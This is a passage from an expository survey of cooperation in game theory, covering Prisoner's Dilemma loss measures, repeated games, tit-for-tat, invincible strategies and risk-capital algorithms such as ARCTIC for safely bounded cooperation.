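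Row could also offer money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. To bring about a given outcome, the leader must pay the follower whatever the follower would gain by deviating from it. In the running game that is always 1. Row can commit to cooperating and pay Column 1 for cooperating too, which leaves Row with 2 and Column with 4. But Row does better by committing to defect and paying Column 1 to cooperate. Row then gets 4 − 1 = 3, and Column gets 0 + 1 = 1, the same as under mutual defection. Their total is 4, compared with 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation.

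### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of what two dominance-avoiding agents lose in the Prisoner's Dilemma is R − P, which is 2 per player in the running game. This difference is easy to interpret if the payoffs are in dollars, but it is less useful for comparing games, because measuring the same payoffs in cents multiplies it by 100.

Computer scientists often use a ratio called the *price of anarchy*, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. It is usually defined for costs, as the worst equilibrium's total cost divided by the lowest possible total. For payoffs, we divide the highest possible total by the worst equilibrium's total, which gives 6/2 = 3 in the running game. The ratio is the same whether payoffs are measured in dollars or cents.

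But adding the same amount to every payoff does change the ratio, as Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) stress in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. If both players receive an extra 10 whatever they do, their incentives stay the same and mutual cooperation still gives each of them 2 more than mutual defection, but the ratio falls from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Subtracting 0.9 from every payoff instead raises the ratio to 4.2/0.2 = 21.

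Piliouras and colleagues show that this affects well-known results, including one about congestion games. In these games, players choose among resources such as roads or machines, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. If x users each face a delay of ax + b, with a and b both at least 0, a classic theorem limits the price of anarchy to 5/2. They describe a machine that takes one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it needs time to reset, so x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. This delay is positive whenever the machine has a user, but b is −1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Once they allow delays like this, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

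Their argument goes beyond constants. They count two games as strategically equivalent if the payoffs differ only by amounts that depend on what *other* players do, since such amounts never affect what a player gains by switching. Suppose we take 3 from each player in the running game whenever the other one cooperates. Defecting still gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, but mutual cooperation now gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each 1, so the game is no longer a dilemma. This change alters R − P as well as the ratio, and any sensible measure of loss should respond to it, because it changes how much each player benefits from the other's cooperation. The criticism is convincing about fixed amounts, but it doesn't show that a measure of loss should depend on incentives alone, since the loss comes entirely from R being greater than P, which doesn't affect what a player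 gains by switching.

Measuring the share of the available gain that the players lose avoids the problems with units and fixed amounts. This share is the best outcome the players could reach together minus what they get, divided by the best outcome minus a baseline. Piliouras and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes with what each agent can guarantee itself, which makes the maximin value a natural baseline. In the running game the best outcome is 3, the baseline is 1 and the players get 1, so they lose all of the gain. In the Traveler's Dilemma the baseline is 2. Two agents who give up only the claim of 100 can lose as little as 1/98 of the gain, while two who keep eliminating claims until only 2 is left lose all of it. The measure equals 100% in every Prisoner's Dilemma, even one where cooperation would be worth only a cent more to each player, so it should be reported together with R −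 P.

### How much would the players have to share?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead measure how much the players would have to change the game before cooperating became the dominant action. In their scheme, every player signs a binding contract to keep a proportion s of their own payoff and divide the rest equally among the others. The *symmetrical self-interest level* is the largest s at which the contract resolves the dilemma.

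In the running game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Under the contract, the cooperator bears only s of that cost and receives a proportion 1 − s of the other's gain. Cooperating is better when

3(1 − s) > s, which means s < 3/4.

So each player can keep at most three quarters of their payoff. At exactly three quarters, the two actions are equally good. If each keeps 70%, cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 1.2 against a defector, while defecting earns 2.8 and 1. Cooperating is then dominant and the only safe action.

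This threshold is equivalent to the one in the earlier example of a kind player, because a player who keeps three quarters of their own payoff and receives a quarter of the other's gives the other's payoff a third as much weight as their own. The contract creates this weighting even if the player isn't kind, but players must be able to transfer payoffs and enforce the agreement.

Dominance-avoiding agents could accept such a contract if it takes effect only when both sign. If the other player refuses, signing changes nothing. If both sign at 70%, both cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. A safe agent could sign too, because cooperating under the contract guarantees it 1.2, compared with 1 without the contract.

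Rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the measure, so the objection about fixed amounts doesn't apply to it. But it doesn't show how much agents lose by avoiding dominated actions. Willis and colleagues find a level of 2/3 for both Chicken and the Stag Hunt, so players must share more there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet agents that avoid dominated actions can cooperate in both games without a contract. The levels are higher because Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when cooperating is dominant, while these agents can cooperate whenever cooperating isn't dominated.

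Larger groups generally have to share more. Willis and colleagues extend the running game to three players. Each cooperator gives up 1, and the other two players split a benefit of 3 equally. Each player can then keep at most 3/5 of their earnings. The same calculation for n players gives a limit of 3/(n + 2), or 3/10 for a group of eight. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit and gives the other three 0.4 each, so cooperating becomes dominant only if everyone keeps less than 40% of their earnings.

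How much players can keep depends on who benefits from whom, as well as on the size of the group. In another three-player version, the players form a circle, and each cooperator gives the whole benefit of 3 to the next player. If each player divides the shared part of their payoff equally between the other two, each can again keep at most 3/5. But if each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits them, everyone can keep 3/4, as in the two-player game.

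## Does playing the game repeatedly remove the obstacle?

When the same two players play repeatedly, as with commitment, it matters whether an agent applies the rule against dominated actions to each action or to its whole policy. An agent that applies the rule to each action treats every round as a single Prisoner's Dilemma, called the *stage game*, so it always defects, however long the game lasts.

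An agent can instead apply the rule to its *plan*, which specifies an action for every possible history of earlier rounds. It may then cooperate, because always defecting is no longer best against every opponent.

### Actions and plans

Consider an opponent who cooperates until the other player first defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this plan Grim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash had already described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. These are a player's expected total payoffs:

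| Player's plan | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays Grim | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| Grim | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Always defecting is the best of these plans against the two opponents who ignore what the player does. But against Grim, it gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, 13 in total, while the other two plans each get 30.

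How likely must another round be for Grim's threat to work? Let δ (delta) be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can stand for the probability that the game continues, or for impatience. Against Grim, cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ),

and defecting now is worth

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. For general payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A player who waits a few rounds before defecting faces the same comparison then. So if δ is at least one third, Grim is a best response to Grim, and two players who both follow it are in a Nash equilibrium and always cooperate. The condition is easy to meet with these payoffs, since a game with a continuation probability of one third lasts only a round and a half on average. If δ is below one third,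 no threat can sustain constant cooperation, because a player who defects can get at least 1 in every later round by continuing to defect.

Cooperation requires less patience if it only has to avoid being dominated. An opponent might always cooperate from the second round on if the player cooperated in the first, and otherwise always defect. The player then gives up 1 by cooperating once, but can earn 4 a round instead of 1 afterward, which is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/4. Below 1/4, even this reward is too small to make up for the initial loss, so always defecting strictly dominates every plan that opens with cooperation.

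Safety is harder to satisfy. An agent that opens with cooperation may get 0 in the first round, and can then guarantee only 1 in each later round. If δ is 0.9, its worst-case total is at most 9, even though it could have guaranteed 10. A plan that opens with cooperation is therefore unsafe whenever the first round counts, even if no other plan dominates it.

### The folk theorem

Many other outcomes can be equilibria too. Take any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. By the *folk theorem*, if the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. In a two-player game with mixed strategies, that lowest payoff is the player's maximin value, which is 1 in the running example.

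The proof uses the same kind of threat as Grim. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to the maximin value forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that carrying out such a threat may hurt the punisher, which makes it hard to believe. They show that in two-player games, patient players can reach the same outcomes with threats they would want to carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the stage game, so Grim's threat is already credible.

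But cooperation is only one of the equilibria the theorem allows. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating with someone who will defect anyway. An equilibrium can also be unequal. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column defects in every second round, with Grim's punishment for any other behaviour. Row averages 1.5 and Column 3.5. A patient Row accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Repetition makes cooperation possible for agents that choose among plans, but they still need some reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium rather than another.

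### When the players know the last round

Grim's threat works only if there are later rounds in which to punish defection. Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten no punishment can follow, so both defect, as in a single game. In round nine they know that both will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This is called *backward induction*, and it leaves each player with 10 instead of the 30 they would have got from constant cooperation.

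Avoiding dominated plans isn't enough to produce this collapse. Against Grim, the best plan in a ten-round game is to cooperate in the first nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 31. No plan strictly dominates this one, because none does better against Grim. Always cooperating is strictly dominated, because switching to defection in round ten earns 1 more against any opponent. To extend this reasoning to each earlier round, a player must be sure how the other will behave in later rounds.

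Some philosophers have challenged that certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument requires a player to expect defection in the next round even after a long run of mutual cooperation, though that run should have made the player doubt the theory behind the expectation. It also discusses an attempt to extend the argument to games without a known end. A shopkeeper who lives less than a thousand years and makes at most one sale a second can't have more than 10¹² dealings with a customer. If both know this, they could in principle work backwards from that limit and never deal honestly. The extension fails if there is always some chance of another round, because then there is no limit. If that chance does run out, the extension works only if both know exactly when, and each knows that the other knows.

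Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how little doubt it takes to stop the collapse. In their model, Column thinks there is a small probability h that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. Row is in fact free to do anything and wants only the highest total payoff. The argument, in the running payoffs, goes roughly like this:

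1. If Row ever fails to copy Column's cooperation, Column learns that Row isn't a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both get 1 in every remaining round.
2. Column can try cooperating until Row first defects. Compared with mutual defection, this costs Column at most 1 if Row is free to choose, and brings 2 more per round if Row really plays tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, Column's expected gain is at least 2hn − 1, which is large when n is large.
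3. Row therefore has a valuable reputation to protect. Defecting on a cooperating Column brings Row 1 extra now and ends the cooperation, so while many rounds remain Row does better by acting like a tit-for-tat player.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on h but not on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, their bound implies that nobody defects while more than 5/h + 3 rounds remain. With a one-in-ten chance of a tit-for-tat player, that is 53 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 947. The true number of defections may be much smaller. In an example with slightly different payoffs, where Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, but defection should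 occur only in the last one.

The doubt can even be about what the other player knows. Suppose Row isn't a tit-for-tat player and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still acts like a tit-for-tat player, and Column pretends to believe it because Column benefits from doing so. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly finds that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

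Whether the players cooperate depends largely on which kind of oddity they suspect. Kreps and colleagues also tried a model in which each player thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then one possible equilibrium, but constant defection remains another, and if only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin show more generally that a suitably chosen oddity can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows, however small its probability. So the 1982 result explains cooperation only if tit-for-tat is a natural thing to suspect. Laboratory evidence gives the model some support. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

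None of this helps an agent if everyone knows that it applies the rule round by round. Column is certain what the agent will do next, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

### Tit-for-tat's record

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each entry was a program for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and it played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63, even though its entrants had seen the results of the first. In the second tournament, Axelrod didn't tell entrants how long the matches would be, so they couldn't plan around the last round.

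Axelrod credited the result to four traits of tit-for-tat. It is *nice*, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates at once but forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and it is simple enough for an opponent to work out.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any individual match. It defects only in the round after its opponent defects, so it can never exploit an opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. It won because its matches tended to settle into cooperation, which gave both sides a high score.

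How well a program does depends on its opponents, and a field of programs that never responded to the other player's moves would have favoured constant defection. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative that could escape from cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so it might well have won Axelrod's tournament if the random numbers had been different. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about the study, reports that when they entered every strategy available to them, the best of Axelrod's entries came only 16th. Researchers had trained almost all of the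 top fifteen by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

*The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) makes a more basic objection to Axelrod's further simulation, in which successful strategies became more common over time. By limiting which strategies could take part, Axelrod had removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects. When Nachbar kept the equilibria of the finite game, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation sometimes flourished for long periods first.

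### Never earning less than the opponent

Tournament scores are weak evidence of how a strategy would fare against an opponent designed to beat it. In *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, Wang and Lin (2020) instead look for *invincible* strategies, which are guaranteed an average payoff no lower than their opponent's over an endless game. Some invincible strategies are also nice, meaning they are never the first to defect, so any two of them cooperate forever and get 3 each per round.

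Wang and Lin consider strategies that look only at the previous round. Four probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy, apart from its opening move:

- p₁ after both players cooperated
- p₂ after it cooperated and the opponent defected
- p₃ after it defected and the opponent cooperated
- p₄ after both defected.

The strategy is invincible exactly when p₄ = 0, p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1 and p₂ ≠ 1. The strategy is also "nice" if it cooperates in the first round and p₁ = 1.

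Tit-for-tat has the probabilities (1, 0, 1, 0). It is nice, and it is also invincible because its p₄ is 0, its p₂ and p₃ add up to 1, and its p₂ isn't 1. A constant defector beats it in the first round, but one round doesn't change the average over an endless game. A limit on the total loss would be a stricter requirement. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections and has the probabilities (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), isn't invincible because its p₄ is above 0. It cooperates with a constant defector a third of the time, and averages 2/3 per round while the defector averages 2.

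A fact that Akin uses in his own analysis gives a short proof that the three conditions are enough. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with each of the four outcomes, in the same order. Over a long game, a player switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one switch. So

v₁(1 − p₁) + v₂(1 − p₂) = v₃p₃ + v₄p₄.

If p₄ is 0, then v₂(1 − p₂) ≤ v₃p₃. Since p₃ ≤ 1 − p₂, it follows that v₂(1 − p₂) ≤ v₃(1 − p₂). Dividing by 1 − p₂, which isn't 0, gives v₂ ≤ v₃. The strategy is therefore the lone cooperator no more often than its opponent is. Their payoffs differ only in rounds where exactly one of them cooperates. The proof holds however much the opponent remembers and however cleverly it plays.

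The guarantee protects against *extortion strategies*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. For example, an extortion strategy can keep its average gain over a payoff of 1 at three times the opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who wants the highest payoff then does best by cooperating and accepting the smaller share. But the extorter can't get more than an invincible opponent. Its gain can be three times the opponent's without being larger only if both gains are zero, so each player averages 1. The invincible player avoids the unequal deal but gets less than it would have by accepting it.

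Because p₄ is 0, two invincible players who both defect in the same round will never cooperate again, even if the first defection was a mistake.

A guarantee of never earning less than the maximin value concerns only a player's own payoff, while a guarantee of never earning less than the opponent compares two players' payoffs, so it makes sense only if they are in comparable units. In the running game, a player who never earns less than the opponent also never earns less than the maximin value, which is 1. The two payoffs in any round add up to at least 2, so a player who averages at least as much as the opponent averages at least 1.

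The reverse doesn't hold, because a strategy can guarantee the maximin value of 1 without being invincible. One example is a version of tit-for-tat that ignores half of the defections against it while it is cooperating, so its cooperation probabilities are (1, 1/2, 1, 0). It isn't invincible, because p₂ and p₃ add up to more than 1. The switching equation gives v₃ = v₂/2, so its average payoff is 3v₁ + 2v₂ + v₄, which is never below 1. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 2.75 against it, while the strategy averages 1.75, still above the maximin value. The opponent would have done better by cooperating throughout, which would have given each player 3.

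In other games, an invincible strategy can fall short of the maximin value. Wang and Lin show that the same three conditions describe invincible strategies in Chicken. With the earlier Chicken payoffs, a driver can guarantee 1 by always swerving. A driver who always goes straight is invincible, because the other driver can never get a higher payoff, but if the other also goes straight, both get 0 in every round. Tit-for-tat also averages 0 against that opponent, because it swerves once and then goes straight forever.

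## How much cooperation can an agent afford while guaranteeing its payoff?

A plan that opens with cooperation may be only slightly unsafe. A designer could accept a small loss, fixed in advance, in return for a chance of long cooperation.

In a single round, a small loss buys very little. If an agent cooperates with probability p, the worst opponent defects, and the agent expects pS + (1 − p)P, which equals P − p(P − S). An epsilon-safe agent can't expect less than P − ε, so

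p ≤ ε/(P − S).

In the running example, P − S is 1, so an agent willing to risk losing 0.05 in expected payoff can cooperate at most one time in twenty. Two such agents expect 1.10 each, compared with 3 from full cooperation. For a given risk, the limit depends only on P and S, so making mutual cooperation a hundred times more valuable wouldn't let the agent cooperate more often.

### Two fully safe agents never begin

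Over a longer game, an agent can guarantee its total payoff instead of its payoff in each round. This is less restrictive because a surplus in one round can offset a loss in another. The most an agent can guarantee over n rounds is nP, where P is the payoff for mutual defection. It can get at least that much by always defecting, and it can't get more against an opponent who always defects.

Two agents that guarantee this full amount still can't get started with each other:

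1. Against a constant defector, each act of cooperation costs P − S, and no later round makes up for it. An agent that guarantees nP therefore never cooperates with a constant defector.
2. A partner who has defected in every round so far might be a constant defector. So the agent never cooperates until its partner has cooperated at least once.
3. When two such agents meet, neither has seen the other cooperate, so both defect in round one. Each enters round two having seen only defection, so both defect again, and so on to the end.

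Making the game longer doesn't make cooperation possible. Even if each agent is almost certain that the other would return a first act of cooperation, the guarantee has to cover every opponent, including the unlikely ones. In a game of a million rounds, each agent therefore gives up two million in payoff to avoid the risk of losing 1.

An agent that accepts that loss of 1 can escape the deadlock. In the running game, tit-for-tat's total never falls more than P − S below nP, however long the game lasts. Tit-for-tat gets S only when it cooperates and the opponent defects. It then defects until the opponent cooperates again, and in that round it gets T. So between any two rounds in which it gets S, it gets T at least once. T + S is 4, more than the 2 it would get from two rounds of mutual defection. At most one S has no T to offset it, which lowers the total by P − S, or 1. Over 100 rounds,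 tit-for-tat's worst case is 99 instead of 100, while two tit-for-tat players get 300 each.

The bound holds only if T + S is at least 2P, which isn't true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, an opponent who alternated between defecting and cooperating would hold tit-for-tat to an average of 2 per round, half a point below P. Grim can lose at most P − S in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because it never cooperates again after its opponent defects.

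### Risking only what you have won

Tit-for-tat and Grim each take one fixed risk at the start, but an agent can also adjust its risk during the game, taking more when the opponent has been generous.

In McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection algorithm, the agent keeps a running allowance and may play only strategies whose worst-case expected loss is within it. After each round, the agent adds to the allowance what its strategy earned above the maximin value, or subtracts any shortfall, and then adds a small top-up. The top-up in round t is β/t, where β is the gap between the maximin value and the lowest payoff in the game.

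In the running game β is 1, so the agent's total expected loss is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 5.2 over 100 rounds and 7.5 over 1,000. This limit keeps growing, but the average loss it allows per round shrinks toward zero. When McCracken and Bowling applied the rule to 24 programs from the rock-paper-scissors competition, 15 scored significantly higher than before and none scored significantly lower.

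Removing the top-up gives a stricter rule, and its guarantee holds for a game of any length. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent who plays badly can give the agent a *gift*, an expected payoff above the value of the game. Its rule, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, starts with a budget of zero, adds each gift, and lets the agent risk no more than the budget. The agent can therefore profit from an opponent's mistakes without putting the value of the game at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible, but disproved the conjecture in later work.

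The agent has to count expected winnings and ignore luck. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors moves at random in round one and wins, which happens one time in three. If it risks that win by playing rock in round two, an opponent who foresees this plays paper. Its expected total over the two rounds is −1/3, below the 0 it could have guaranteed. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the lucky win adds nothing to the amount the agent may risk, because random play has an expected payoff of 0 against any move.

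Hidden information makes gifts harder to count. In poker, an agent can't always tell whether a bet was a mistake. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* describes the pessimistic solution, which is to assume the opponent is playing the most damaging strategy consistent with the cards and bets the agent has observed. In the same paper, Jeary and Turrini adapt the rule for agents that know only an approximate equilibrium, by measuring gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy.

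This version was tested on a simplified poker game with six cards, in 1,000-hand matches repeated 40,000 times. The starting strategy guaranteed a payoff of −0.0611 per hand, which is negative because the first player is at a disadvantage. Against an opponent who chose at random, the strategy won 0.14 per hand without the rule and 0.27 with it. Against an opponent who played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to the best possible counter-strategy, the rule still reduced the average loss from 0.041 to 0.035.

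In the running game, a player's expected payoff is 1 + 3q − p, so the budget rises by 3 whenever the opponent cooperates and falls by the agent's own probability of cooperating. An agent that starts with a budget of zero can still cooperate with tit-for-tat. It defects in round one while tit-for-tat cooperates, which raises its budget to 3. That is enough for it to cooperate in round two, when tit-for-tat retaliates, and from round three onward both cooperate. The agent earns only 2 less than it would have by cooperating throughout, and it never risks its guarantee.

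But Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule wouldn't make this choice by itself. Given a forecast of the opponent's next move, it tells the agent to play the best reply within its budget, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that reply is always to defect. The budget limits how much the agent can cooperate while guaranteeing its payoff, but the agent needs some other reason to cooperate.

### Cooperation as an investment

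*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls the budget *risk capital*, after the money an investor is prepared to lose, and treats cooperation as an investment that a willing partner repays with interest.

Their agent weighs two beliefs about how its opponent will respond to whatever strategy it picks:

- Under the *adversarial* belief, the opponent responds with whatever hurts the agent most. The best strategy is then the maximin strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.
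- Under the *cooperation-promoting* belief, the opponent watches how likely the agent is to cooperate. If that probability reaches a threshold x, the opponent cooperates at least as much in later rounds as it does now. If it falls short, the opponent cooperates no more than it does now.

Players move at the same time, so an opponent can't actually respond to a choice the agent makes in the same round. Roman and colleagues say the beliefs are a mathematical convenience that lets one formula cover both an enemy and a friend.

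The algorithm, which they call ARCTIC after the initials of the paper's title, works as follows:

1. Set the capital ε to 0 and work out the maximin value.
2. Form a mixed belief that gives weight ε to the cooperation-promoting belief and 1 − ε to the adversarial one.
3. Play the best strategy under this mixed belief.
4. Add to ε the expected payoff of that strategy against what the opponent did, minus the maximin value. Divide this change by the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, and never let ε exceed 1.
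5. Return to step 2 for the next round.

With no capital, the agent is certain that it faces an enemy, so it defects. When a partner cooperates, the capital grows, and the agent gives more weight to the possibility that cooperation will benefit it. If the partner then defects, the capital shrinks and the agent becomes more likely to defect, much as tit-for-tat does. An agent with a lot of capital can keep cooperating after a single defection.

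How much capital does the agent need before it cooperates? In the running game, cooperating with probability p costs it p now. If the friendly belief is right, each later round brings 3 more, because the partner cooperates instead of defecting. Roman and colleagues' condition for cooperating then becomes

p ≤ 3ε(δ + δ² + δ³ + …),

where δ is again the weight on the next round. They used 0.9 in their simulations, so in a long game the bracket adds up to about 9, and the agent is willing to cooperate with certainty once ε reaches 1/27, or about 0.04.

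This is less cautious than it sounds. ε is a fraction of the payoff range, which is 4 in the running game, so capital of 0.04 is worth 0.16. A defector could take 1 from the agent in that round, about six times what the agent had won. The general proof that the mixed belief is ε-safe assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. When the belief is about a whole game, those payoffs have to be totals over many rounds, but step 4 measures capital on the scale of a single round. To keep the strict guarantee, the agent also has to obey the one-round limit of ε/(P − S), with ε measured in the game's own payoffs.

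### How fast capital can grow

Proposition 5 of the same paper uses the one-round limit to show how quickly a very small starting risk can grow into full cooperation. Suppose the partner defects at first and then rewards cooperation. When the agent cooperates with probability p in one round, its expected payoff in the next round is dp above the maximin value. The agent adds this return to its capital, which limits its probability of cooperating.

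Let pₖ be the highest probability of cooperating that the agent can afford in round k. Each new round adds the return on an investment made two rounds earlier, so

pₖ = pₖ₋₁ + C·pₖ₋₂, where C = d/(P − S).

A sequence like this soon grows by a constant factor in each round,

g = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2,

and the agent reaches full cooperation after about I rounds, where I is the logarithm of 1/ε to base g, rounded up.

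When C = 1, ε = 0.01 and P − S = 1, the growth factor is 1.618, the golden ratio, and I is 10. The exact probabilities of cooperating are the Fibonacci numbers divided by 100 (0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.21, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.89), after which the agent cooperates with certainty. Starting with a tenth of the capital adds only about five rounds.

The proposition turns this into a bound on what safety costs. Let V be the most that any agent could earn from the cooperative partner over n rounds. An ε-safe agent falls short of V by at least

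(I/n)V − dε(gᴵ⁺¹ − 1)/(g − 1).

The first term is what full cooperation would have earned during the build-up, and the second is what the agent earns by cooperating partially. In the example, with d = 1 and payoffs measured from the maximin value, the shortfall is about 6.8. It stops growing once the agent reaches full cooperation, so it is 7% of V in a game of 100 rounds and 0.7% in a game of 1,000.

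The proof needs two small corrections. It starts from a first-round probability of ε, but the paper's formula gives ε/(P − S), which equals ε only if P − S is 1. That is impossible in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1, the scale Roman and colleagues use, because R and T must exceed P. In their experiments P − S is 1/4, so the agent can start at 4ε. With ε = 0.01 and C = 1, it needs about seven rounds instead of ten. The bound also omits the maximin payoff that the agent collects during the build-up, so it is correct only when payoffs are measured relative to that value, as in the example. Neither correction changes the growth factor.

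A more serious difficulty is that the capital grows this way only if the players can see each other's probabilities. Roman and colleagues say that the partner in their cooperation-promoting belief can see intended mixed strategies. In most games, though, a player sees only the other's action, so someone who planned to cooperate with probability 0.01 and ended up defecting looks just like someone who never considered cooperating.

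If players see only actions, the deadlock returns in a slightly weaker form. Suppose two agents play the running game, and each will risk losing at most 0.01 in expectation over the whole game. Until one of them cooperates, each sees exactly what it would see against a constant defector. Against a constant defector, such an agent can cooperate at most 0.01 times on average in the entire game. The chance that it cooperates first is therefore at most 1%, and the chance that either agent ever cooperates is at most 2%. In at least 98% of games, both defect in every round, even if the game lasts a million rounds.

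The small risk is still worth taking. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 2% chance of cooperation worth nearly 2,000 adds almost 40 to each agent's expected payoff. But this is far from the nearly optimal cooperation that the proposition suggests. When only actions are visible, cooperation is certain to start only if at least one player risks the full P − S once, as tit-for-tat does. In a long game this risk is also small, though it could be large if a single betrayal causes a severe loss.

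### What happened when they tried it

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC in games of 100 rounds, averaging over 200 runs. It soon cooperated with tit-for-tat at the threshold rate x and cooperated very little with a constant defector. With a copy of itself, it built up capital more slowly. Two copies that start with no capital should be stuck in the deadlock, but a random 5% disturbance to the players' actions made each sometimes cooperate by accident. These accidental gifts probably allowed them to start building capital.

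They then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. They divided the running game's payoffs by four, so each player would get 75 from 100 rounds of mutual cooperation and 25 from 100 rounds of mutual defection. They trained each type of agent from three random seeds and averaged the results over 300 test games. The unguarded agent in the table learned under the cooperation-promoting belief alone.

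| Agent | Score against its own type | Score against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 25.01 | 25.00 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 34.12 | 24.82 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 45.35 | 24.64 |
| Unguarded cooperative agent | 55.21 | 9.89 |

A lone cooperator loses 0.25 per round on this scale, so the score of 24.82 means that ARCTIC cooperated with the defector about 0.7 times in 100 rounds, and the score of 24.64 means about 1.4 times. The unguarded agent cooperated about 60 times. ARCTIC's protection worked well but not perfectly, because an agent with no capital, facing an opponent who gives it none, should never cooperate.

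The gains from cooperation were more modest. With no starting capital, two ARCTIC agents captured 18% of the difference between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and with capital of 1 they captured 41%. This is partly because Roman and colleagues set the threshold at one half. Two agents that each cooperate half the time would score 50, not the 75 of full cooperation, so the 45.35 scored with capital of 1 is close to the target. That capital is also much larger than the tiny risk in Proposition 5. It equals the whole payoff range, enough to cover the losses from four rounds of cooperation with a defector.

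ARCTIC gave up more in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is risky but no action is dominated. The standard learner scored 99.53 out of 100 against its own type, while two ARCTIC agents scored 27.02 each with no starting capital and 73.36 with a starting capital of 1. Against an agent that always defected, the standard learner scored 0.13 and ARCTIC scored 24.85. A designer who expects mostly friendly partners would give up a lot of payoff for that protection.

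Three seeds are too few to say much about how reliably this training works, and both games have only two actions. Still, the results support the claim that an agent can limit its losses and cooperate to some extent.

### Building trust across different games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that is slightly willing to cooperate usually acts like one that is unwilling. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, study a setting where small amounts of goodwill are easier to see. Two agents play a sequence of different games, each once. In every game, each player has 16 actions, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and both players know the payoffs.

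Each agent has an *attitude* toward the other, a number A between −1 and 1. It chooses its action as if its payoff were its own payoff plus A times the other agent's. At 0 it is indifferent to the other's payoff, at 1 it wants the highest total, and at −1 it is spiteful. The agents don't know each other's attitudes, so each has to infer the other's attitude from the other's moves.

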